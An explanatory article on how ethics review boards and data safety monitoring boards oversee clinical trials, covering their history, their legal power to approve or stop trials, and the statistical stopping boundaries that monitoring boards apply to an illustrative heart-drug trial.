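# Data safety monitoring boards and ethics review boards as independent vetoes on research

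## What are monitoring boards and ethics review boards, and why do they exist?

Two kinds of committee can stop a clinical trial, an experiment that tests a medical treatment on people. An ethics review board (called an institutional review board, or IRB, in the United States and a research ethics committee in the United Kingdom) reviews a study's plan and decides whether it may begin and, later, whether it may continue. A data safety monitoring board, or data monitoring committee, reviews a trial's results as they come in and advises the organisation behind the trial to continue, change or stop it. An ethics board's refusal generally binds the researchers, while a monitoring board's recommendation is formally only advice. Both kinds of committee took shape in the 1960s and 1970s. Some writers on AI policy have recently looked to them as models for outside review of powerful AI systems before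 release.

### The parts of a trial

Suppose a drug company has a pill that, in a small study, seemed to protect people who had survived a heart attack from dying of another. To find out whether it does, the company plans a trial with 6,000 patients at eighty hospitals. The company is the trial's sponsor, meaning it initiates the trial and is responsible for it. A university or government agency can also be a sponsor. The doctors who enrol and look after the patients are the investigators. Everyone follows a protocol, a document that fixes in advance who may enter the trial, what they take, for how long, and which outcome will be used to judge whether the pill works (here, death from any cause within three years).

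Half the patients get the pill. The other half, the control group, get an identical-looking dummy, or placebo, and both groups get the usual heart drugs. The control group shows the rate at which people who have had a heart attack die without the pill. A computer assigns patients to the groups by chance, which is called randomisation. If doctors chose, they might give the pill to healthier patients, which would make it look better than it is. Blinding means that neither patients nor doctors know who is taking what, so hope or suspicion cannot affect how they report a symptom or judge a borderline heart attack. An adverse event is any medical harm a patient suffers during the trial, whether or not the treatment caused it.

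Randomizing patients needs a justification, because a doctor ordinarily owes a patient the treatment she thinks best, and in a randomized trial she lets a computer choose. The usual justification is equipoise, real uncertainty about which treatment is better. In *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, DeMets, Furberg and Friedman (2006) describe equipoise as the informed scientific and medical communities not knowing which approach in the trial is preferable. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that a doctor with a hunch may still ethically enrol patients as long as her expert colleagues honestly disagree; otherwise, hardly any trial could start.

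A trial is meant to end equipoise, though, and the evidence may do so well before the last patient's last visit. From then on, patients in the worse-off group are taking a risk to answer a question that has already been answered.

### One trial, two committees

Before the heart trial can enrol anyone, an ethics review board must approve the protocol and the consent form. In the United States, a board has at least five members, including a scientist, someone whose main concerns are not scientific, and someone with no other tie to the institution. Under the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, the board must find that the trial minimizes risks and that the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the knowledge the trial may produce. For the heart pill, the board might insist on excluding patients with failing kidneys, or send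 back a consent form that mentions the placebo only on page nine. Once the trial is running, the board reviews it again at intervals, and the investigators or the sponsor must report significant developments in between.

Ethics board members do not normally see the comparison between the groups. According to FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance for sponsors, an ethics board will generally have access only to blinded figures. Suppose that after eighteen months 100 of the 6,000 patients have died. The investigators and the ethics board may both know the total, but neither can conclude much from it, because the patients have damaged hearts and the planners expected about that many deaths. The monitoring board sees that 62 of the dead had been taking the pill and 38 the placebo.

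Some harms can be detected without such a comparison. A single case of agranulocytosis, a collapse in white blood cells so rare that a drug is the likely cause, can be enough for the company's own safety staff to raise the alarm. But when the drug may be adding cases of a problem that patients would have anyway, only counting the cases in each group will show it, and somebody has to be allowed to do that.

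The company appoints the monitoring board, sometimes together with the steering committee of investigators and company staff that manages the trial. The board typically has three to seven members, including doctors who know the disease, at least one biostatistician, and sometimes an ethicist or a patients' representative. FDA advises that members should have no other part in the trial and, apart from their fee, no ongoing financial relationship with the sponsor or its direct competitors. It also warns against appointing people with strong known views on the treatment, which is a non-financial conflict of interest. A written charter, ideally in place before the first patient enrols, specifies which data the members will see, when they will meet and what they can recommend.

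In a trial of several years, the board typically meets every six to twelve months. DeMets and colleagues describe a meeting that usually begins with an open session, in which an investigator answers questions about recruitment, missing data and patients who have stopped taking their tablets, and nobody mentions results by group. The outsiders then leave, and a statistician takes the members through the results for each treatment group, known as the unblinded data. Some meetings include an interim analysis, a planned look at whether the evidence already favours one treatment. The board sends the company a recommendation without the figures behind it.

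The FDA requires a monitoring board only for emergency research in which researchers may treat patients without their consent, for instance because the patients are unconscious. It strongly recommends one wherever patients risk death or serious illness, and a heart trial of this size would almost certainly have one. If the board never advises stopping, the trial runs its full three years. The statisticians then close the database, reveal which treatment each patient received and compare the groups, and the company sees for the first time whether its pill works.

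### How ethics review began

American judges wrote the Nuremberg Code into their 1947 verdict on Nazi doctors who had carried out lethal experiments on concentration camp prisoners. Its first principle requires the subject's voluntary consent, and its last requires the scientist in charge to be ready to end the experiment if he has reason to think that continuing will injure, disable or kill the subject. The Code made the experimenter responsible for both and did not mention a review committee. The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' associations, also relied on the physician's conscience when it adopted the Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. In 1975 it added a requirement that an independent committee review the protocol.

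By then it had become much harder to argue that research could be left to the researcher's conscience. In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He described 22 studies in which reputable investigators had put people at risk, in most cases apparently without telling them. In one, doctors injected live cancer cells into hospital patients and told them only that they would be receiving some cells. Beecher thought the more reliable safeguard was an informed and conscientious investigator, not a committee. But earlier that year the US Surgeon General had made review by a committee of the researcher's institutional colleagues a condition of research grants from the Public Health Service, the federal government's medical service.

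Meanwhile, the Public Health Service was running its notorious syphilis study in and around Tuskegee, Alabama. Since 1932 its doctors had followed some 600 Black men, about 400 of them with syphilis, to see how the disease progresses without treatment. They told the men that they had "bad blood". When penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, they withheld it. In 1969 a panel of experts convened by the Centers for Disease Control reviewed the study and advised continuing it. It ended in 1972, after a former Public Health Service employee, Peter Buxtun, took the story to the press.

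Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required review boards at institutions that received federal health research money and set up a commission to identify the principles that research should follow. The commission's Belmont Report (1979) is based on three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires weighing risks against benefits, and justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. The commissioners cited the treatment of the Tuskegee men as an example of injustice. In 1991 more than a dozen federal departments and agencies adopted shared regulations based on these principles, known as the Common Rule. It covers research that those agencies conduct or fund, while the FDA's own similar rules cover the imaginary company and its heart pill.

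In both Beecher's cases and Tuskegee, researchers decided among themselves which risks other people would run, and most of those people did not know about the risks. A board that includes at least one outsider and reads the protocol and consent form before anyone enrols has a fair chance of catching this. It is much less likely to catch a problem that emerges, say, eighteen months into a reasonable, well-explained trial.

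### How monitoring boards began

That problem became prominent in the 1960s, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began to pay for large trials spread over many hospitals. At a public meeting of the FDA (2001), Susan Ellenberg, the statistician who chaired the working group on the agency's first monitoring board guidance, gave one account of how the boards began, cautioning that other people might have different ones. By her account, an NIH trial was comparing several diabetes drugs with placebo. Early on, more patients were dying of heart disease on one of the drugs, the opposite of what everyone had hoped. The investigators had no statistical plan for this and did not know what to do. Their instinct was to call in experts who were not as invested in the trial.

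The idea took official form in 1967. The National Heart Institute, part of NIH, was funding the Coronary Drug Project, which tested five drugs that alter blood fats against placebo in 8,341 people who had had a heart attack. The institute was unsure how best to organise and oversee a trial with 53 clinical sites, so it commissioned a report from a committee led by Bernard Greenberg, a biostatistician at the University of North Carolina. The Greenberg Report circulated for two decades before a journal printed it in 1988. In the passages that DeMets and colleagues quote, the committee called a board of senior experts who contribute no data to the study "almost essential". It also asked for a way to end a trial early if the data had already answered the question, if the trial clearly never would, or if advances elsewhere had made it unnecessary. The institute was to end a trial early only on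 the recommendation of consultants.

FDA explains in its short history of monitoring boards that someone has to examine a trial's accumulating results to keep patients safe, but the people who designed and run the trial cannot be expected to judge those results with full objectivity and should not see them broken down by treatment group.

Practice was slower to change. Until 1968, investigators in the Coronary Drug Project received the outcome data as it came in. That April, the project's outside advisers, its Policy Board, recommended that a Safety Monitoring Committee review the data instead. The new committee was barely independent by present standards. Its first members were staff of the institute and the data centre, the chairman of the steering committee, the director of the centre that read the electrocardiograms, and one outside statistician. Other outsiders joined later.

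Another reason to keep results from the people who run a trial is that knowing the results changes what they do, even if their judgment is perfect. Ellenberg, Fleming and DeMets (2002), in *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials*, point out that investigators who see one treatment ahead may stop enrolling patients, enrol only certain kinds, or stop urging patients to keep taking the other treatment. A sponsor that sees no effect on the main outcome and a strong one on a lesser outcome may be tempted to make the lesser outcome the main one.

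A trial of two HIV drugs, ddI and ddC, began in December 1990 with 467 patients for whom the standard drug had not worked. When the board first looked at the data, in August 1991, the disease had progressed or caused death in 19 patients on ddI and 39 on ddC. Six patients on ddI and 12 on ddC had died. Taken by itself, a gap in progression that wide would arise by chance less than once in a hundred times if the drugs were equal. But the board had seen 58 of the 243 events the trial needed, and the gap fell short of the protocol's threshold, so the board advised continuing. A year later the count was 130 on each drug. At the end it was 157 on ddI and 152 on ddC, with 100 deaths on ddI and 88 on ddC. This was a small advantage for ddC, which had looked clearly worse at the first review.

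Ellenberg and her co-authors think it very unlikely that the trial would have continued if its first figures had been widely published, because patients and doctors were desperate for something that worked. That seems right, and doctors would then have treated patients based on a difference that was not real. One trial cannot show how often early leads disappear like this, and Ellenberg and her co-authors presumably chose this one because the reversal was so complete.

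Drug companies adopted monitoring boards later than the government did. Ellenberg told the FDA meeting that before the 1990s, companies used them in some trials, mostly of heart treatments in which death was the main outcome. Companies then began to run more trials of that kind, and more of them with government agencies that already used the boards routinely. Better statistical methods for interim analysis also helped. The boards have since spread to smaller trials, rare diseases and research on newborns, and some companies have one board monitor all the trials of a drug.

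The move into industry also changed the conflict of interest that the boards were meant to contain. The doctors of the Coronary Drug Project had hopes and reputations that depended on their results. A company also has a product to sell, and it chooses the board's members and receives their advice.

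## Which of the two can really say no, and who can overrule it?

The company behind the heart pill may reject its monitoring board's advice, but neither it nor the hospitals running the trial may overrule an ethics board's refusal. In the United States, no higher body will hear an appeal against that refusal.

### The ethics board's power

American ethics boards draw their authority from two sets of rules, which match almost word for word on the points that matter here. The first is the Common Rule, part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Its current wording is in *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The second is the FDA's rules, which are in *Institutional Review Boards* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

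Section 46.109 of the Common Rule allows an ethics review board to approve a study, require changes before approving it, or disapprove it. Approval normally takes a majority vote at a meeting that most members attend, including at least one whose main concerns are not scientific. For some low-risk studies, and for small changes to studies already under way, the chair or one experienced member can approve alone, but only a full meeting can disapprove.

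Under Section 46.112, officials of a hospital or university cannot overrule an ethics review board's refusal, because they may not approve a study that no board has approved. They may still block a study that the board has approved. A hospital director could turn the heart trial away because she needs the beds, but she could not accept it over the board's objection, however much money came with it.

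The FDA can also refuse to consider data from an unapproved trial in support of an application to sell the drug. The company may still have to submit the results under other rules, so unfavorable results could count against the drug.

The ethics review board keeps its power after the first patient enrols. Under section 46.113 (*Suspension or termination of IRB approval of research*, eCFR, June 2026), it may suspend or end its approval if researchers are not following its requirements, or if the study has been associated with unexpected serious harm to participants. It must give reasons and promptly tell the investigator, the institution and the federal agency concerned. Under the FDA's rules an approval lasts a year at most, so a three-year trial needs several. Since 2018 the Common Rule has generally not required yearly review of low-risk studies, or of studies that have only data analysis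 left. Researchers need the board's agreement before they change the protocol, except to remove an immediate danger to patients.

An ethics board's refusal applies only to the hospitals it covers. If each of the eighty hospitals in the heart trial uses its own board and one board refuses, the company loses only that hospital. If all eighty shared a board, as the FDA allows, one refusal would exclude them all. Since January 2020, the Common Rule has required a single board, with some exceptions, for federally funded research at several American institutions. One board's approval or refusal therefore affects more hospitals than it used to.

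### Who can overrule an ethics board

An ethics review board that refuses a study must explain why in writing and let the investigator respond, in person or on paper. The response goes to the same board, and the FDA's rules provide no appeal to anyone else.

Officials cannot approve research without approval from an ethics board, but nothing in the FDA's rules bars a company from taking a refused protocol to a second board. The hospitals would have to accept the second board's review, and a hospital that trusts its own committee may refuse.

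The government can also remove the requirement for ethics review. The FDA may waive it for a study or a class of studies if the sponsor applies. The heads of other agencies have a similar power under the Common Rule, unless another law prevents it, but they must show that the alternative procedure fits the Belmont principles and generally must publish notice in advance. In a life-threatening emergency with no time for review, a doctor may give a patient an experimental drug and report it to the board within five working days. These exemptions don't give researchers a way to appeal a board's decision.

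The FDA can inspect ethics review boards, demand corrections, make them withhold approval of new studies and, after a hearing, disqualify them. But it uses these powers when a board has broken the rules, so a board that follows the rules and is merely too strict has little to fear. The board, the institution or the FDA can withdraw a study's permission, while a board's refusal is hard for anyone to reverse.

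In the EU, *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014*, known as the Clinical Trials Regulation, requires both scientific and ethical review before a drug trial can go ahead, and leaves the organisation of ethical review to national law. It defines an ethics committee as an independent body that a member state sets up under its own law and that takes account of the views of laypeople, especially patients. Article 8 requires a member state to refuse a trial if an ethics committee has issued a negative opinion that, under national law, is valid for the whole country. Such an opinion therefore binds the government as well as the company. The state must provide an appeal against its refusal, but the form of the appeal varies from country to country.

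The United Kingdom has a simpler route. A researcher whose application is rejected can revise it and apply again, or appeal. Under the long-standing procedure of the Health Research Authority, the public body that oversees research ethics committees in England, an appeal sends the same application to a different committee for a fresh opinion. That independent committee can overturn the refusal, but the researcher's employer cannot. This seems better than the American system for a researcher who has met an unreasonable board, although it also gives a risky study a second chance.

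### The monitoring board's power

Under the FDA's 2024 draft guidance, the final decision on whether to stop a trial "is the sponsor's". The data safety monitoring board usually advises the sponsor to continue as planned. It can also recommend a lower dose, a new warning in the consent form, tighter entry criteria, or a pause in enrolment until some uncertainty is resolved.

The guidance was still a draft in late July 2026, when the FDA listed it as "not final nor is it in effect". The March 2006 version stands until the agency finalises the new one. This matters little for who decides, because FDA guidance only makes recommendations and no FDA regulation gives a monitoring board the power to stop a trial.

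The FDA requires a monitoring board only for emergency research without consent, where the ethics board may not approve a trial unless the sponsor sets up an independent monitoring board. The National Institutes of Health also requires one, as a condition of funding, for multi-site trials of treatments that carry risk. In ordinary trials, ethics boards must check, where appropriate, that the research plan provides adequately for monitoring the data, so an ethics board that thought the heart trial too dangerous to run without outside monitors could withhold approval until the company appointed some.

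The table compares the two committees for a drug trial under FDA rules, with foreign practice where it differs.

| | Ethics review board | Monitoring board |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | The research institution, or an outside organisation whose board it agrees to use; in the EU, national law governs | The sponsor, the trial's steering committee, or both |
| Who pays | FDA rules do not specify; in practice the institution, or the sponsor through fees | The sponsor |
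| What it sees | The protocol, the consent form and reports of problems; generally no results by treatment group | Results by treatment group, for both benefit and harm |
| When it acts | Before the trial starts, then at least once a year | At scheduled meetings while the trial runs, and at extra ones if needed |
| What happens if it says nothing | The trial cannot start, or its approval runs out | The trial continues |
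| Whether its decision binds | Yes, at the sites it covers | No; the sponsor decides |
| Who hears an appeal | US: nobody beyond the board itself. UK: a second committee. EU: whatever body national law provides | Nobody; the sponsor can decline the advice |

### Why companies usually take the advice

When a company considers rejecting its monitoring board's advice, only the board has seen the evidence. Suppose the board advises stopping the heart trial because 62 patients have died on the pill and 38 on the placebo. Following FDA's advice, it sends the company its reasons and the minimum data needed for a decision. If the executives refuse without looking closely and more patients die, they will struggle to defend themselves. If they ask for the full figures and then continue, people at the company will know that more patients have died on the pill. Any later change to the protocol will look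 as if that knowledge prompted it, and the trial may no longer convince a regulator even if the pill's results improve. The FDA suggests that sponsors plan in advance how to limit who sees the numbers while the company decides. This reduces the damage, but does not remove it, because someone still has to see them.

The board's advice may not stay private. When the FDA announced the draft, it explained that its rules require a sponsor to investigate whether it must report a board's recommendation about an increased rate of serious, unanticipated harms. If the sponsor finds a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the increase, it must send the FDA that finding and the supporting material, which could include the board's report. It may also have to tell every investigator in the trial. The FDA also asks sponsors to tell it about safety recommendations that don't meet this threshold, such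 as advice to lower the dose because of unpleasant but not serious side effects.

The FDA counts a monitoring board's recommendations among the significant developments that ethics boards must be told about. An ethics board that learns of unexpected serious harm can suspend its approval, and the company cannot overrule it. A recommendation from the monitoring board, which has the data, can therefore lead to a binding decision by the ethics board. This depends on the sponsor or investigators passing it on promptly and in enough detail for the ethics board to act.

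The FDA can stop the trial on its own authority. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* defines a clinical hold as an order to delay a proposed trial or suspend one already running. (An IND is an investigational new drug application, which a company files before it tests a new drug on people.) FDA's *Clinical Hold / Refusal to File Meetings* summarizes the grounds for a hold as possible significant risks to participants or other serious deficiencies in the study. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification*, no new patients may join a running trial and receive the drug during a hold. Patients already on the drug normally come off it, unless the FDA allows them to continue for their own safety.

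A hold is binding, but the FDA's other comments on a company's plans may not be. A 2010 edition of the same regulations describes some of the agency's communications with sponsors as "solely advisory" unless a hold order comes with them. The company can respond to a hold, but the agency that imposed it decides whether to lift it. In guidance from 2000, the FDA committed to replying within 30 days of a complete response.

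FDA rules require a sponsor that finds its drug poses an unreasonable and significant risk to stop the trials concerned within five working days. If a monitoring board warns of such a risk, the company can lawfully continue those trials only if it believes the board is wrong about the danger.

These pressures all concern harm, so they are much weaker when a board advises stopping because the pill does nothing, which the FDA calls futility, or because it clearly works. A trial of a useless but harmless pill gives the company no drug reactions to report and the FDA less reason to impose a hold. When the pill appears to work, the company may have a respectable reason to continue, because the FDA advises boards and sponsors to consider before stopping whether they have enough data on safety, how long the benefit lasts and important subgroups. Sponsors have sometimes contested their boards' advice,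 and in principle they have the most room to do so in cases like these.

The company can also ignore a recommendation to continue, because neither kind of committee can force anyone to do research. It may stop the trial because it has run out of money or wants to back another drug.

### What happens when nobody decides

If a snowstorm cancelled both committees' meetings, a heart trial awaiting the ethics board's vote could not start, because it needs the board's approval. A trial already under way would continue, and its several thousand patients would keep taking their tablets, even if the monitoring board had planned to review the trial's deaths that day.

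The law requires an ethics board to approve a trial before it begins and again each year. After an ordinary meeting, a monitoring board sends the company a message, which may be one sentence recommending that the trial continue as designed. The company can continue without that message, so a monitoring board that wants to stop or change the trial has to object and then persuade the company.

The difference makes some sense. Before a trial starts, waiting exposes no participant to the experimental treatment, though it may harm future patients if the treatment works. Once a trial is running, stopping it takes away a treatment that may be helping patients, and the sponsor may never manage to restart it once people know the results. If every missed meeting halted a trial, some trials would end for reasons unrelated to the evidence. But a trial can also continue because its monitoring board meets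 too seldom or receives its data late, just as it would if the board had looked carefully and found nothing wrong.

Regulators do not always treat their own silence as a refusal. In the United States, a company may begin testing a new drug 30 days after the FDA receives its application if the FDA has not imposed a hold, but it still needs an ethics board's approval. Under the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, if a member state does not announce its decision in time, the conclusion of the joint scientific assessment counts as its decision, so at least on paper, a trial can go ahead in a country whose authorities never answered. The EU's questions and answers on the regulation (2023) include an entry on the validity of these "decisions by tacit approval".

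A sponsor can choose to make its trial wait for the monitoring board's approval. In some short trials, patients might receive every dose before the board has time to meet, which would make its advice worthless. For such trials, the FDA suggests arrangements such as a pause before each increase in dose. The charter can then provide that nobody receives the higher dose until the board has reviewed the data from the lower one and agreed. But the sponsor imposes this rule on itself, and under the FDA's draft guidance it still makes the final decision.

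## How does a monitoring board decide when to stop a trial?

A monitoring board usually has to decide whether to recommend stopping a trial before much of the data has been collected. So before the trial starts, its statisticians set stopping boundaries, which specify how strong the evidence must be at each interim analysis for the board to consider stopping. These boundaries address the risk of mistaking luck for an effect, but the board also has to weigh several other problems.

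Suppose the company testing the heart pill expects 250 deaths over the three years, and the board will look at the results after every 50. That makes four interim analyses and a final one. At each, a statistician calculates a z-score by dividing the difference between the groups by its standard error, the amount such a difference typically varies by chance. In a large trial with equal groups, where only a small share of patients die, the z-score is roughly the gap in deaths divided by the square root of total deaths. If 62 patients have died on the pill and 38 on the placebo, the gap is 24 and the square root of 100 is 10, so z is about 2.4. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this wide, in either direction, if the pill does nothing. A z of 1.96 gives a p-value of 0.05, and a z of 2.4 gives about 0.016.

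### Why five looks need a stricter test

By convention, a result is statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A company that tests a useless pill once, at the end of the trial, has a 5% chance of a false positive, a result that wrongly suggests the pill has an effect. If the board applies the same test at five evenly spaced points in the trial, and stops the first time the p-value is below 0.05, the chance rises to about 14%.

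Each look adds to the risk of a false positive. At the first look, 5% of trials of useless pills cross the line, and some of the other 95% cross it later by chance. The University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of course slides, puts the total at 8.3% after two looks, 10.7% after three, 12.6% after four and 14.2% after five. If each look used entirely new patients, the total after five would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. It is lower because the looks share data. The 100 deaths at the second look include the 50 from the first, so the two z-scores tend to move together (their correlation is √(50/100), or 0.71). At the fifth look, the board has already seen four-fifths of the deaths.

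Looking more often makes it worse. The medical statistician Stuart Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives 19% for ten looks and 53% for a thousand. With no limit on the number of looks, a false positive is certain sooner or later. (The figure of nearly 19% for five looks, which DeMets, Pocock and Julian (1999) give in *The agonising negative trend in monitoring of clinical trials*, seems to be a slip, since it matches the figure for ten.)

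As an example, Pocock analysed a trial of two drug combinations for advanced lymphoma as if the investigators had checked the results after about every 25 patients. At the first check, tumours had responded in 3 of 14 patients on one combination and 5 of 11 on the other. By the third, the two were almost level, at 18 of 40 and 17 of 36. At the fifth, they were at 23 of 67 and 31 of 59, with a p-value of about 0.04. Although this would have been significant in a trial with a single planned test, Pocock considered it interesting but inconclusive after five checks.

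### Three boundaries

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold, the same at every look. Pocock calculated in 1977 that with five looks, requiring a p-value below 0.0158 each time (a z of about 2.41) keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. With ten looks, the threshold is about 0.01. The drawback is that a trial with a final p-value of 0.03 fails, although the same data would have counted as a success if nobody had looked earlier. To keep the same chance of detecting a real effect, the company has to enrol more patients. According to the University of Washington slides, Pocock recommends against his own procedure.

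In 1979, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a stopping boundary that starts very high and falls with each look at the data. With five looks, the z-score at look k must reach 2.04 × √(5/k), which gives 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28 and 2.04. The first threshold corresponds to a p-value of about 0.000005, or one in 200,000, and the last to 0.041, close to the usual 0.05.

In the heart trial, the formula requires a gap of about 32 deaths between the two groups at every look. After 50 deaths, that is an extreme split of roughly 41 to 9, but after 250 it is roughly 141 to 109. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, explain why a trial's organisers might want to require such strong evidence early on. The first patients may not resemble the later ones, there are few deaths to count, and chance may not yet have balanced the two groups. The company also needs hardly any extra patients, because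 the final threshold is so close to the ordinary one.

The Haybittle-Peto boundary is the oldest of the common stopping boundaries. John Haybittle suggested it in 1971, and Richard Peto's group developed it. It sets a p-value threshold of 0.001 for stopping at every interim look and the usual 0.05 at the end. It is easy to explain and works whenever the board meets. Four interim looks at 0.001 add at most 0.004 to the risk of a false positive, which a statistician can offset by setting the final threshold at 0.046.

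The table shows what each boundary would require in the heart trial. The gap is the approximate difference in deaths between the groups.

| Deaths so far | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming | Haybittle–Peto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | z 2.41 (p 0.016), gap 17 | z 4.56 (p 0.000005), gap 32 | z 3.29 (p 0.001), gap 23 |
| 100 | z 2.41 (p 0.016), gap 24 | z 3.23 (p 0.001), gap 32 | z 3.29 (p 0.001), gap 33 |
| 150 | z 2.41 (p 0.016), gap 30 | z 2.63 (p 0.008), gap 32 | z 3.29 (p 0.001), gap 40 |
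| 200 | z 2.41 (p 0.016), gap 34 | z 2.28 (p 0.023), gap 32 | z 3.29 (p 0.001), gap 47 |
| 250 (final) | z 2.41 (p 0.016), gap 38 | z 2.04 (p 0.041), gap 32 | z 1.96 (p 0.05), gap 31 |

Under the Haybittle–Peto column, a trial can end in success with a smaller lead than one that was not enough to stop it earlier. Suppose the pill is ahead by 40 deaths at the fourth look. That is short of the 47 needed to stop, so the trial continues. Over the last 50 deaths the lead shrinks to 32, and the company announces a success, which is strange when a lead of 40 was unconvincing. The University of Washington slides call this a reversal of fortune, and show that the O'Brien–Fleming boundary falls as steeply as a boundary can without allowing it.

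The choice of boundary matters to the heart trial's board because the trial's gap of 24 at the second look is almost exactly on Pocock's boundary and well short of the other two.

### Spending the error as the trial goes along

Pocock's boundary and O'Brien and Fleming's both assume a fixed number of evenly spaced interim analyses. In practice, boards meet when their members are available, and deaths don't occur at regular intervals. After the board of a large beta-blocker trial recommended stopping, critics asked how its O'Brien–Fleming boundary would have changed if the members had decided to meet again a month later. Gordon Lan and David DeMets drew on that experience when they published the alpha-spending function in 1983.

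Alpha is the false positive rate that the trial's planners are willing to accept. Instead of fixing the dates of the looks, they fix how much of alpha the trial may have used up by any stage. They measure the stage by the information fraction, t, which in a trial like this is the number of deaths so far divided by the number planned. The most popular spending function closely imitates the O'Brien–Fleming boundary:

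α\*(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(2.2414 / √t)]

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal z-score falls below x. This is the one-sided version with a total alpha of 0.025, and a z-score exceeds 2.2414 by chance 1.25% of the time. A trial with the usual two-sided 5% level applies the function twice, once for benefit and once for harm. Some statisticians instead put the whole 0.05 into the formula, replacing 2.2414 with 1.96. By the halfway point, that version has spent about 0.0056 of the alpha, compared with 0.0031 for the two one-sided functions combined, so trial planners should specify which version they are using.

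The University of Washington slides work through a trial planned for 200 deaths, using a formula that doesn't require the board's meeting times to be set in advance. The board first meets after 58 deaths, when t, the fraction of planned deaths, is 0.29. The formula allows a total false-positive probability of only about 0.00003 by then, which puts the first boundary at a z-score of 4.00. At the next meeting, after 110 deaths, t is 0.55 and the permitted total is 0.0025. Software sets the second boundary at 2.81, so that the probability of crossing either boundary by chance is 0.0025. At the end of the trial, the permitted total is the full 0.025 and the boundary is 1.97.

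Another function, α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t), approximates Pocock's boundary. Halfway through a trial, it has spent 0.0155 of the 0.025, according to *Spending functions*, a chapter of the manual for the trial-design software gsDesign. The O'Brien–Fleming type has spent 0.0015 by then. If a board skips a planned meeting, the unspent alpha carries over to later analyses. In one of the manual's examples, cancelling the last interim look lowers the final boundary from 2.03 to 2.01.

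A board could abuse this flexibility by meeting more often as the results approached the boundary. DeMets and Lan report that with the usual functions this barely changes the false positive rate, even if the board more than doubles the frequency of its meetings. Someone who chose an unusual function and timed the looks to exploit it could double the rate, but even the most calculated attempts to exploit the common functions raised it no more than might happen by accident.

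### When the trial looks hopeless

A board also has to consider stopping a trial that is very unlikely to show a benefit, because continuing it would expose patients to side effects and cost money for no purpose. The usual measure is conditional power, the probability that the trial will end with a positive result, given the data so far and an assumption about the data still to come.

Suppose the heart trial had gone differently. It is halfway through, with 125 deaths, and the pill group has had about six fewer than the other group, which gives a z-score of 0.5. The calculation uses a running total called the B-value, which is the z-score multiplied by √t, where t is the fraction of the trial completed. Here it is 0.5 × √0.5, or 0.354. The B-value is convenient because the final z-score equals the current B-value plus whatever the second half of the trial adds, and chance in the second half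 is independent of chance in the first. To reach a final z-score of 1.96, the second half must add 1.96 − 0.354 = 1.606.

The chance of that depends on how well the pill works. If the current trend continues, the second half should add another 0.354 on average. If the pill works as well as the planners hoped, the average amount added depends on the size of the trial. A trial with 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the effect it was built to find, has an average final z-score of 3.24 when that effect is real (1.96 plus 1.28), and the second half contributes half of that, or 1.62. In each case the actual contribution varies by chance around the average, with a standard deviation of √0.5, or 0.707.

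| Assumption about the second half | Average contribution | Shortfall from 1.606, in standard deviations | Conditional power |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trend so far continues | 0.354 | 1.77 | 4% |
| The pill works as well as planned | 1.621 | −0.02 | 51% |
| The pill does nothing | 0 | 2.27 | 1% |

The same data therefore give the heart trial a 4% or a 51% chance of success, depending on the treatment effect assumed for the rest of the trial. (If the trial also has an O'Brien–Fleming boundary, its final threshold is 2.04 and the figures are about 3% and 46%.) Boards commonly consider stopping when conditional power is below 10% or 20%, a range that *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes as typical. The heart trial falls below that range under one assumption and well above it under the other.

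Neither assumption is very safe. If the pill worked as planned, a result as weak as 0.5 at the halfway point would happen less than 4% of the time, so the data make the optimistic assumption doubtful. But half a trial is not much evidence for the current trend either. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the results so far, runs from a moderate harm to a little more than the planned benefit, and the current trend is only the middle of that range.

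One solution is to average the trial's chance of success over the possible effects, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. Statisticians call this average predictive power. If the board starts with no opinion about the pill, predictive power here is just over 10%, which is below a cut-off of 20% but above one of 10%. The calculation doesn't settle much, but it helps the members see where they disagree. A cardiologist who wants to continue has to believe that the first 125 deaths were unlucky, and she may have reasons. Perhaps the pill takes a year to work, or many patients started it late.

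A binding futility rule requires a trial to stop once it crosses the threshold. Ciolino and colleagues recommend against binding rules because they prevent the board from considering anything else it knows. A trial of intensive blood-sugar control after stroke used non-binding futility thresholds, though it did stop when it crossed one after 1,151 of 1,400 planned patients. Stopping for futility cannot create a false claim of benefit, but it makes the trial more likely to miss a real benefit and leaves a less precise answer, with less information on secondary outcomes. Conditional power can also be low even though the drug helps some patients, because it harms others.

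### Why boards stop sooner for harm

In the heart trial as it stands, the pill group has had 24 more deaths than the comparison group at the second look. If the boundary for harm mirrored the O'Brien–Fleming boundary for benefit, the board would not consider stopping until the gap reached 32. Few boards would be comfortable waiting that long. Under the FDA's draft guidance, it is usually appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit.

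Boards usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, mainly because the two mistakes have different consequences. If a board wrongly stops a trial for benefit, doctors may prescribe a useless drug for years, and it may be impossible to run another trial with a placebo group. If it wrongly stops for harm, patients in the trial go back to the usual treatment, and other patients miss out on a drug that wasn't yet available to them. It is also hard to justify keeping people on a drug just to prove beyond doubt that it kills them.

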